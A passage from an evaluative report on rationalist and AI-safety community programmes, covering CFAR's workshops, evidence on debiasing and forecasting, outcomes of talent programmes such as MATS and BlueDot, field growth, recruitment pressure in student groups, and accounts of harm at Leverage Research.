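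Several people thought Salamon was too hard on CFAR. One said it had made good progress and had designed a workshop that was good for most people, which is difficult because biases can offset each other. For example, people tend to underestimate how long projects will take and to undervalue rewards far in the future. Someone with both biases may start about the right number of projects, while someone who corrects only the first may give up on things worth doing.

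A former CFAR employee argued that the task was extremely hard. CFAR may have found few people with the right abilities to begin with, and the training might take ten years to produce results. This could be true, but someone could use the same argument to defend almost any training from criticism for a decade.

People have credited CFAR with benefits that don't require better judgement about AI. Salamon thinks it taught some useful thinking skills, helped many people find friends and collaborators, and probably helped effective altruists keep caring about whether their beliefs were true. Someone who had attended CFAR workshops credited them with a permanent increase in their sense of control over their own life.

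Another commenter had hoped that CFAR would invent "rationality trials", which would test rationality as a boxing match tests a boxer. The trials would be hard to cheat at and would predict success elsewhere. Someone who knew CFAR's work replied that many people there had looked at the problem briefly, found it hard and moved on.

### Workshops since 2025

After four workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022, CFAR held no more of its main workshops until November 2025. It ran another in Texas in January 2026 and announced a third, in the San Francisco Bay Area, for 30 September to 4 October. The new workshops last about four and a half days and have around 25 guests, who pay up to $5,000 each. About two-thirds of the material comes from the old workshops.

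CFAR has changed its incentives more than its classes. Most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would reduce AI risk in some other way. In *What's going on at CFAR?* Salamon says that it no longer asks for money on those grounds, or tells guests that attending will reduce the risk. The instructors now work part-time, which makes it easier for them to admit that something isn't working. She intends to close CFAR if it can't fund itself this way. CFAR has since missed its fundraising target, but it said that donations had helped pay for the 2026 workshops.

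The new structure removes some reasons to mislead people but does not add a test of judgement. Salamon says randomised trials have not verified most of what CFAR teaches. Her signs of success from November include friendly conversations, relaxed instructors and very good ratings for an exercise in which guests took turns helping each other with a problem. These show that people enjoyed themselves and may have learned something, but CFAR relied on much the same kind of evidence before.

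CFAR knows about the gap and, in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, asks readers what data it should collect. It also envies people at the Burning Man festival, who experiment with their identities but have to repair electronic sculptures in a desert too, which soon shows them whether their ideas work.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and wrote its handbook, commented that people should stay away. He said some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had pursued aims they did not always disclose, though he thought this caused no problem for at least 95% of participants. He gave few details, so readers can't judge the particular cases, but Salamon's account supports the general point about undisclosed aims.

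### Independent research on debiasing

Psychologists have tested many other ways to reduce bias, usually with better controls. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in educational settings. The researchers say in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a summary for general readers, that the effects were modest even when the training worked. People needed a lot of practice and immediate feedback. Training on a range of biases helped most, according to the University of Queensland (2025). One of the researchers said there that people tend to remember only the times they were right, so they need someone to show them their errors.

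Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that tested whether training against cognitive bias has lasting benefits and whether those benefits carry over to other situations. Only 12 studies had tested people at least two weeks after the training. Eleven of those used games or videos, and most found that the games still reduced bias at the later test. In one, people who had played a game showed less confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes) eight weeks later, while a professionally made training video had no effect on it.

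Korteling and colleagues set a stricter standard for whether a skill carries over. Researchers had to measure people's behaviour in a realistic setting without telling them it was a test. Only one of the 12 studies met this standard. That study found signs that the training carried over, but Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

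This research mildly supports CFAR's premise that training can improve judgement, but it is discouraging about CFAR's method. Training can reduce particular biases for a couple of months, and CFAR's workshops are longer and more varied than most of the training in these studies. The best results, however, come from repeated practice on problems with known answers, and people who use internal double crux to think about AI risk have no known answer to check their conclusions against.

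### Training people to forecast

Forecasters can eventually check their predictions against what happened. The best evidence on training comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned some of them to short training in probabilistic reasoning, which covered base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and common biases.

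*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports that forecasters who received less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of a control group over four years of tournaments. That is a large improvement for so little training, and much better evidence than CFAR has for its workshops. It supports the rationalists' belief that people can learn to judge probabilities better. But most of the questions had answers within about a year, and they concerned a world that was changing fairly slowly.

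### How well the communities forecast AI

If years of practice at reasoning had given the rationalists better judgement about AI, their forecasts should show it, but their early record is poor. In 2001 the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a small team with the right insight might build an AI that improved itself very quickly and overtook the rest of the world. He was also sceptical of neural networks, but the systems that have since come closest to human abilities are neural networks, built by large companies at enormous expense. An AI may still take over in the way he described, but he did not foresee how today's systems would be developed.

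Later forecasts erred in the other direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published an influential report that estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. Her median estimate for when this would become affordable was about 2050. Two years later she revised it to about 2040.

The communities also had successes. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong. He expected AI systems to improve by reasoning in steps, companies to spend $100 million on training a single model, and the United States to restrict exports of AI chips, all of which happened. He also expected AI propaganda to have split the internet into separate ideological territories by now, which has happened far less than he predicted. The communities' most basic judgement, that AI might become extremely powerful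 within their lifetimes and deserved serious study, looks much better now than it did to most scientists in 2005.

People remember this post partly because it turned out well, so we can't use it to judge the average LessWrong forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a fairer test in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament partly compared the communities with skilled outsiders.

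The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The participants then exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

The institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent eight weeks looking for the questions their disagreement depended on, much as in double crux. The discussions helped each side understand the other but did little to settle who was right. The worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

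In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against events. On the questions resolved so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. On four questions about AI, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%.

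One of the four questions was when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had disagreed about nearly the same question around the start of 2022. The table gives the Brier penalty for each forecast (lower is better).

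| Forecaster | Chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | At most 0.71 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | About 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky came closest, but all four thought the event unlikely. Each would have scored much better, at 0.25, by saying 50%. One question is also far too little evidence to rank people's judgement.

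Superforecasters, who had exceptional records of calibration, did worse at forecasting AI than people who knew the subject. This is some evidence against the idea that general reasoning matters most. It fits an objection one of Salamon's readers made in 2016, that knowledge of a field usually matters more than general skill at thinking. But some experts may have done better only because they were already excited or frightened by AI, and so expected it to improve quickly.

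The experts' better record on AI progress does not show that their higher estimates of the danger are right. Someone can correctly predict that AI will soon do advanced mathematics and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

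## Do the programmes change careers and add useful research?

CFAR struggled to test its workshops because good judgement is hard to measure. Career programmes can at least check whether former students now work in AI safety, but the case for recruiting also depends on whether the programme is the reason they do and whether their work is good.

### What people say influenced them

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives 329 people's answers from 2023, some of which are in this table.

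| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. CFAR is not on the published list, which includes influences named by as few as five people. Far more people named Yudkowsky's essays than the CFAR workshops that grew out of them.

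The 60% is probably too high. The funder ran the survey, so respondents may have thought first of the things it paid for. The team also got some respondents' names from the programmes, which would tend to suggest people they had helped. The team says it tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the results.

The survey also leaves out people who left the field. If a university group put off one student for every student it drew into AI safety, the survey would still show 25%, because the team had no reason to contact the students who went elsewhere. The answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was new and small, so they provide little evidence about the programmes that have grown most since.

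An important influence may also have changed only when someone entered the field. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks that knowing people at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously may have sped things up by about six months. Brewer's colleague Julian Hazell says a grant and a fellowship were very important, but would probably have found a way into AI governance without them. Max Nadeau, another colleague, planned to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area for a workshop and stayed six weeks. Someone Nadeau met there offered a teaching job at a machine-learning bootcamp, which led to an internship. Nadeau calls the workshop "extremely random" and a major acceleration. All three could truthfully put a programme among their top four influences, even if it sped up one person's career by months and changed the whole course of another's.

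### How a rise can overstate the effect

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares how many of the people accepted onto its course were working on AI safety before and after it. BlueDot accepted 342 people and judged from their applications that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts, and sent them a survey. It found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time, which it reports as 37%, although 123 of 342 is 36%.

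BlueDot then looked up what the 105 newcomers had written about their plans when they applied.

| Position when they applied | People working on AI safety in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Already working on it | 18 |
| Wanted to, with tentative plans | 85 |
| Had other career plans, or none | 20 |
| Total | 123 |

BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. If all 20 came because of the course and the other 85 would have come anyway, 103 people would have been working on AI safety without it. The course would then have caused only 6 of the 31 percentage points by which the share rose.

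Even 6 points may overstate BlueDot's effect. People applied in early 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November, so some of the 20 might have become interested in AI without the course. BlueDot also admits that in 2022 it usually didn't know who attended the sessions, so some of the people it counts as successes may have skipped much of the course.

The course may still have helped the 85 find jobs sooner, as BlueDot says it did. If each started six months earlier, that would add about 42 years of work in total, compared with 100 years if the 20 each stay for five years. Both durations are invented, but they show why a programme that mostly helps people start sooner can still be worth running, and why its organisers should not count each of those people as a new career.

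### What MATS and ARENA report

MATS admits people who are much closer to a research job, and its figures are higher. According to its latest figure, about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. The best-documented figure is older and comes from *MATS alumni impact analysis*, which reports that 78% of the alumni who answered a 2024 survey were doing alignment research.

Only 72 people, 46% of those from the first four programmes, answered the survey, and about 85 did not. The true share doing alignment research was therefore between 36%, if none of the 85 were, and 90%, if all of them were. It was probably below the 78% found among respondents, since people who have left a field are less likely to fill in a survey about it.

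MATS also asked the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. They could choose more than one answer, but at least about a quarter thought they might have done alignment research anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field without MATS, though their answer also suggests that they valued the programme highly.

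A survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, and MATS treats its results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer. In the published summary's table, at least 83% of respondents from every recent cohort were at an AI safety organisation, but the text gives the figure as 50% to 80% or more.

When asked how MATS helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make someone more useful to the field, but a stronger CV or a reference may only help one capable person get a job ahead of another.

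ARENA's results are harder to judge because it surveys people on the last day of the course. Of the 26 people in its early summer 2026 course, six had job offers that predated the course. ARENA says another six were in a hiring process by the end, two of them as a direct result of being there. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to apply, and one was heading for a neighbouring field. But eight of the 26 had come from AI safety work or fellowships, so the course was partly extra training for people already in the field. In the autumn 2025 course, ARENA counted four participants with confirmed offers, though some of these may have been to continue in jobs they already had.

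Participants felt they had learned a lot, rating their ability to evaluate language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. Their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career rose from 7.4 to 8.7. One said ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. A follow-up a year later would show much better whether the course led to a career.

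In 2025, 74 people took the three-month fellowship at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. GovAI says alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places, but does not say how many.

### The missing comparison

A programme could learn much more by finding out what happened to the people it turned away. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 programmes had published, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and SPAR. Thomas-Walters is a professional evaluator who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. In its 2012 trial, which was tiny, CFAR chose participants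 at random, which none of these programmes is known to have done.

BlueDot now says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of such a role or the number of graduates the figure covers. BlueDot's report on the 2022 course was more informative.

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people who just got into a programme with people who just missed out. The two groups should be very similar, because programmes can't rank applicants precisely. MATS (2026) found that applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. In three cohorts, applicants' scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The test may still have screened out some weak candidates, since people with very low scores rarely became fellows.

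Suppose a programme follows 60 fellows who barely got in and 60 applicants who barely missed. Eighteen months later, 48 of the fellows (80%) and 36 of the others (60%) work in AI safety. The programme's estimated effect is 20 percentage points, or 12 careers, although it would advertise the 80% figure. With groups this small, the true effect could easily be anywhere from 4 to 36 points, so Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programmes.

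Some rejected applicants also try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Some applicants who narrowly miss out will later get into MATS or a similar programme, so simply comparing them with fellows would understate the effect of fellowships. The number of repeat applicants also suggests that many people don't give up on AI safety after one rejection, though it excludes those who did.

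Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not expect to be the sole reason they are hired. He also rejected a commenter's proposal to admit one cohort partly at random. MATS mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and Kidd thought that wasting the best mentors' time could do serious harm with so few years left before very powerful AI. That is a reason not to run a lottery, but Thomas-Walters had proposed only to look up past applicants, which would not affect any mentor. Comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field could also test whether MATS speeds up entry.

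A commenter who had worked with the bootcamp organiser ML4Good raised a different problem, that a comparison of borderline applicants would leave out the best participants. In this person's experience, the top three often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If so, a programme may make the most difference to its borderline participants, even though they achieve less. Data on outstanding applicants who turned down a place could help show who is right.

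Funders may know more than the public does. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed investigations of MATS but never shared them publicly, so outsiders can't check them and other programmes can't learn from them. The audit quickly prompted ML4Good to publish its own impact assessment, with a response rate and full costs, and to say that it would aim to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants.

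### What a career change costs

BlueDot Impact estimated that its 2022 course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, and £7,500 for each of the 20 who may have entered because of the course. Even £7,500 is a small amount to spend on bringing someone into the field, if they stay and do good work.

MATS costs far more. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, each fellow that summer was due a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, on top of housing, meals, travel and staff. Counting only the $27,000, each career change would cost $54,000 if half of the fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and $270,000 if only one in ten would have. Nobody has published the evidence needed to choose between these estimates. Both also leave out the mentors' time, which costs MATS nothing but may be the programme's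 most valuable resource.

Donors have funded the programmes without waiting for better evidence. Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has gone into AI safety talent programmes. Kairos recently raised $50 million, citing a retrospective that covered about 80 people and that Kairos itself called shallow.

### How much the field has grown

The field has certainly grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, compared with 400 in 2022. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and staff in policy, campaigning and similar work from 100 to 500. This is the latest available count of the whole field, and the number is probably higher now.

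The count is rough. Its author searched for organisations with the help of an AI tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A reader from a Cambridge institute listed with 25 staff thought only about a quarter of its staff fitted the description. The count also leaves out researchers who work on safety at universities or companies that don't use the term "AI safety", and another reader expected this omission to outweigh the overcounting.

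The programmes may not have caused the growth in the number of people, since ChatGPT and new money arrived in the same years. But they have certainly trained a large part of the field. If 80% of MATS's 446 fellows work in AI safety, that is about 357 people. Together with BlueDot's almost 1,000 former students, they exceed the entire 2025 count. Either the two programmes share many alumni or the count misses many people, and probably both are true.

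Capabilities research may be growing faster than safety research. The count gives a fitted growth rate of 21% a year for technical safety staff since 2010, while a commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated 30% to 40% a year for capabilities. In five years, a field grows to 2.6 times its size at 21%, and to 4.5 times at 35%, the midpoint of the commenter's range. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. A programme could therefore recruit successfully while safety researchers become a smaller share of the people working on AI.

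### What the recruits have produced

Fellows at MATS have co-authored more than 150 papers, which other researchers have cited over 7,400 times, or about 49 times each on average. At least 37 of the papers have 37 or more citations. These are good numbers for such a young programme. But citations measure attention, and papers about language models now get a lot of attention. Many fellows also worked with established researchers who would have published something in that time anyway.

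In the 2024 survey, 68% of alumni had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. 78% said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS. This figure combines two quite different answers, because someone who chose "possibly" may think it fairly likely that they would have published anyway. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better.

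Conference acceptance is a partial outside check on the research. In the 2025 survey, the largest group from a single cohort was 20 people, of whom 75% had published and 30% had a paper at a leading conference. An earlier follow-up covered only about 18 fellows, whose placements MATS had extended in spring 2024. Of these, 75% had published, and conferences had accepted work by 57% of those who had. Five months after the extension, 61% of the fellows had full-time AI safety jobs and 17% had no job.

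The organisations that alumni founded may matter more than the papers. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The 2025 field count includes four organisations founded by alumni: Apollo Research (19 staff), Timaeus (8), Cadenza Labs (3) and Simplex (2). Together they employ 32 people, about 5% of the technical total. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo would not exist without MATS, where he had time to develop his ideas and found his first colleagues. But the founder of Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, thought that something like its research would probably have come about anyway, more than a year later.

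None of this shows that the research makes AI safer. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said that MATS had helped produce "a huge amount of AI safety research that I'm happy exists", and that its approach looked at least competitive with Redwood's. His praise is notable because he runs a different kind of organisation, but Redwood has hired from MATS, so he is not a neutral judge. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought instead that most current alignment work is useless, but also thought this of most work in any field.

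Independent assessments are rare. AI Safety Camp, which has run on between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, was the only programme Thomas-Walters found that had commissioned an outside evaluation and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research carried out the evaluation and disclosed that Arb's directors were former participants, so it was not fully independent. They warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who might have entered research without it. They also noted that research quality is hard to assess.

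MATS mentors rate their own fellows. Their average scores were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts, and between a quarter and a third of fellows counted as high quality. But the mentors had chosen these fellows and worked on the same projects. The ratings for different abilities also rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors were mostly recording a general impression.

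Kidd thinks that evaluators would need a detailed understanding of AI safety, because the aim is to prevent a catastrophe and easily measured results may be misleading. He points out that experts still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was good or bad for safety. This is a fair objection to judging programmes by citations, but MATS and its funders face the same uncertainty when they decide that the programme is worth expanding. A panel of researchers from outside the network could at least read a random sample of fellows' papers without knowing which programme produced them.

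### Whether the field needs the people it trains

Employers report a shortage of people who can supervise newcomers, according to interviews John Teichman of MATS held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend could not take on many. They instead hired people who needed little supervision and could choose their own research questions, which few new fellowship graduates can do.

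Employers relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted, because a bad hire would take up so much of a senior researcher's time. This supports one defence of fellowships. Thomas-Walters agrees that a programme could save employers a lot of effort by finding and testing candidates, even if every candidate would have entered the field anyway. Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Others thought three months was already too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

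Demand for newcomers may also fall. Interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. Senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone else then had to rewrite. Most technical organisations still wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing line of research, but they expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. If these forecasts are right, the fellowships are training many people for the kind of job most likely to disappear.

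These are impressions from 23 interviews conducted by MATS, which also presents itself to donors as a solution to the talent shortage. When a reader asked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 report had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked. Its conclusions are more credible when they go against its interests, such as the finding that organisations can't absorb the junior researchers it mainly trains.

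The spring 2026 review of talent shortages, which Thomas-Walters cites, reached similar conclusions about mentors and experienced managers. It also found too few grantmakers, with about 30 to 60 people worldwide making AI safety grants. But the review relied heavily on posts by MATS and Coefficient Giving, so it is only partly independent of the interviews.

According to the review, some fellowships rejected most applicants and still left places empty, much as employers have struggled to fill posts that drew hundreds of applicants. Yet MATS's own data suggest that applications are a poor guide to how well people will do. Some of the shortage may therefore come from employers and programmes failing to recognise capable people, which more recruiting would not fix.

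Teichman's interviewees on policy said many technically strong candidates did not understand how governments work, including what each agency does and how laws are made. The interviewees thought people learned this mainly by working in government, so a fellowship in a legislator's office may help more than one spent writing a policy paper alone. Teichman did fewer interviews about policy, and there is little other evidence.

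Better data on hiring would be fairly easy to collect. Thomas-Walters proposes measuring how long jobs stay open, how often organisations readvertise them, and how many people apply for each hire, then asking managers why their searches failed. If junior research jobs fill quickly and senior ones stay open for a year, another cohort of students will add little. The case for spending so much on training depends on what such data would show, but Thomas-Walters had not seen a public test of this kind.

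Some organisations are already starting programmes for experienced people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists several programmes added by early November, including paid research placements at Anthropic for established technical leaders, a fellowship for senior security professionals, and a course in Washington for technical people entering policy. These are too new to have a track record. Meanwhile, MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. This will take up more of the mentors' time now, but MATS hopes that some of the fellows will later become mentors.

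## Do close communities weaken independent judgement or harm members?

Career programmes count the people who take jobs in AI safety, but the count doesn't measure whether they examined the case for the work or just accepted it from friends and organisers. Students who ran effective altruism groups, or nearly joined one, have complained that the groups encourage people to accept the case without examining it. Elsewhere in the communities, a few people have suffered much greater harm, including psychological breakdown and, around one splinter group, violent death.

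### Counting converts

In 2022 a student explained in an online essay why they had avoided their university's effective altruism group, although they had read the Sequences and known about the movement for years. The group invited newcomers to book a walk with a committee member, who would talk about effective altruism and give career advice. This reminded the student of a religious society. A friend at another university took an introductory course, where the organisers invited him to criticise the basic arguments. They thanked him for his objections but gave no answer that satisfied him, then built on the claims he had disputed.

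The student also objected to organisers who read from scripts, or who recorded details of conversations in sales-tracking software without asking. One organiser admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

The essay traced these habits to organisers' goal of producing "highly engaged" members, who are easy to count. Someone who leaves after one talk rarely explains why, and the organiser never meets the friends that person warns off. The student imagined two newcomers, Alice, who has heard many strange ideas and disputes the first assumption she is offered, and Bob, who feels aimless, finds the arguments thrilling and would like them to be true. An organiser who needs a high count of engaged members by the end of the year will spend time with Bob.

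Some of the Bobs then become organisers. If each organiser produces ten engaged members a year, and two of those members take over from them and do the same, the number of such organisers doubles every year. A method that spreads this fast can soon shape most of a movement, whether or not it attracts the right people. The student accepted that one person working on AI safety might be worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who merely sympathised. But when the movement's leaders listed the talents they lacked, they ranked the ability to work out what matters most above technical skill in AI, and Alice is more likely than Bob to have that ability.

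In 2023 a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group described joining the movement as a student. Three months after getting involved, the student flew to San Francisco, at the organisers' expense, for a conference and a retreat where almost everyone said that AI safety was the most important cause. The student knew that this was a poor reason to change their mind, but went home convinced, and other members approved. Some months later, after reading the movement's critics, the student felt "duped". By the student's account, members who doubted that AI should be the priority had to justify their view, but those who believed it did not. The account rests on the experience of one student and a few friends.

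As president, the student made the same mistake with others. At the end of one course, five participants named the problem they thought most pressing. Two chose global health, one climate change, and two AI safety, though neither of the last two had any background in AI. The student encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

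The account also explains why retreats change minds. Participants are in an unfamiliar place, among people they want to impress, and hear confident claims about subjects they know little about. Conversation fills the day, so nobody has time to read the counterarguments. Adam Kaufman's retreat, where he met his future employer in a hot tub, had some of the same features. An organiser can't easily remove the pressure and still keep the useful introductions.

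The former president thought the pay for running the club was "outrageous", since students run other clubs for free, and said being paid had not made them take the role more seriously. They suggested paying only organisers who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

One commenter replied that the movement's leading researchers were often much less certain than the mood in local groups suggested. This person thought organisers chased new AI safety researchers because people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions were hard to count, and wanted AI safety to become a separate movement. A second commenter objected that this would push out people who had reached AI safety through effective altruist reasoning. The second commenter, who had worked with CFAR, said its workshops deliberately used the same intensity, but only to teach people how to think. Salamon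 had already described an exercise that often persuaded participants about AI.

### How a group comes to agree

Every highly engaged member the former president knew had settled on AI safety, except some who already cared about animals or had a strong background in biology. The former president acknowledged probably overestimating organisers' influence, because the people who stayed had mostly arrived with similar views.

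Selection of this kind can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 students start a course, and 20 are already inclined to worry about AI. Ten of those 20 stay on, but only four of the other 80 do. Of the 14 who remain, ten (71%) worry about AI, compared with 20% at the start.

Deference can produce the same agreement, and it makes the agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. A newcomer might think a claim 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4) and then hear three members endorse it, each of whom would be three times as likely to do so if it were true than if it were false. If all three worked it out separately, the odds rise to 27 to 4, or about 87%. If the second and third simply trust the first, their support adds nothing, and the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Someone who hears the same opinion in 30 conversations at a conference can't tell how many of the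 speakers reached it independently.

Deferring to others is often sensible. Most people who accept climate science have never checked a climate model, and they are right to trust those who have. Deference does more damage when people hide it. The former president doubted that many members would admit that they took their cause from 80,000 Hours, because choosing a cause for oneself is supposed to be central to effective altruism.

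The members may also agree because the argument is good. A group could find out fairly cheaply how much each explanation contributes:

- To measure selection, it could ask all newcomers for their views when they enrol and again a year later, including those who leave.
- To measure deference, it could assign students at random to discussion leaders who favour different causes, and see whether the students' opinions follow the leaders'.
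- To test the argument itself, it could give the same readings to people who have no friends or job offers at stake.

No student group is known to have published such a comparison. The closest evidence on the last point comes from the 2022 tournament, where months of debate barely changed the superforecasters' views. This suggests the arguments are less persuasive to skilled outsiders than to students at a retreat. But those forecasters have a poor record on AI, so their resistance doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

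### Student groups in 2026

The clearest change since these complaints is that many students can now join an AI safety group directly. They know what they are joining, which removes the worry that a course about charity will gradually lead them to AI. But a group named for AI safety mainly attracts people who already take it seriously, so agreement among its members is even weaker evidence that they are right.

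Effective altruism groups still exist, and so do some of the old complaints about them. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, published at the University of Pennsylvania in April 2026, reports that the university's group had died out by 2024 because its organisers had graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety. Judged by how many people it won over to the cause, the group had been very successful. Hazem Hassan, a student from Egypt, has since revived it. He says that leading a club multiplies his impact because he can persuade others, and he also hopes it will be fun.

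Hassan is considering AI safety himself, partly because of a paper in which even sceptical superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 7.6%. He compares it to guessing a number from one to 13, with half of humanity dying if the guess is right. But the forecast also covered a future in which the average country's happiness score fell below four out of ten, so 7.6% was not the chance of mass death alone. Hassan had relied on a paper instead of a friend, and had used the sceptics' figure, as critics of deference want people to do. An organiser might have caught the mistake by asking him to explain the number, but would have had little reason to ask if they only wanted another recruit.

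Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's group, told the magazine that the Centre for Effective Altruism had given the club money and mentors whom she found "proselytize-y". She quit because she disliked "how instrumental" she felt. Samuel Ratnam, who now does alignment research, said that the worksheets at a fellowship for high-school students "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned to help run the programme and tried to win others over. He evidently thinks its conclusion was right, and he could be right even if his introduction to AI was one-sided.

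Brian Berkey, a Wharton professor who has worked on effective altruism since its early years, still gives to the global poor and rejects the ethical framework behind longtermism. His example shows that committed members can disagree about AI. But he formed his views before the movement began flying students to conferences, and his job does not depend on the movement.

### Leverage Research

Some people at Leverage Research had colleagues who were also their housemates and friends, so they would have lost much more by leaving than students do when they go home from a weekend retreat.

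Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011 to study psychology and find ways to improve the world on a very large scale. It was legally separate from MIRI and CFAR but belonged to the same social world in the San Francisco Bay Area. It organised early effective altruism summits in 2013 and 2014. The original organisation broke up in 2019, and a smaller one kept the name.

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, who had worked at Leverage Research during the original group's last years, published an account of her time there. She wrote that members believed they might be among the few people able to save the world. They spent many hours on "debugging", in which one person questioned another to find and change the beliefs behind the other's behaviour. The questioner could have power over the other person's job. Towards the end, she wrote, some members feared that others could damage their minds through hidden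 mental influences, which they sometimes called demons. Curzi described symptoms of trauma that continued after she left.

Anders said he was sorry about what she had been through, and Leverage opened an inquiry. Other former members had better memories and said they had learned a lot there. These accounts can all be true, because an organisation with several small teams may treat people very differently. The evidence consists of first-hand accounts and the organisation's review of itself, and no court has made findings about them.

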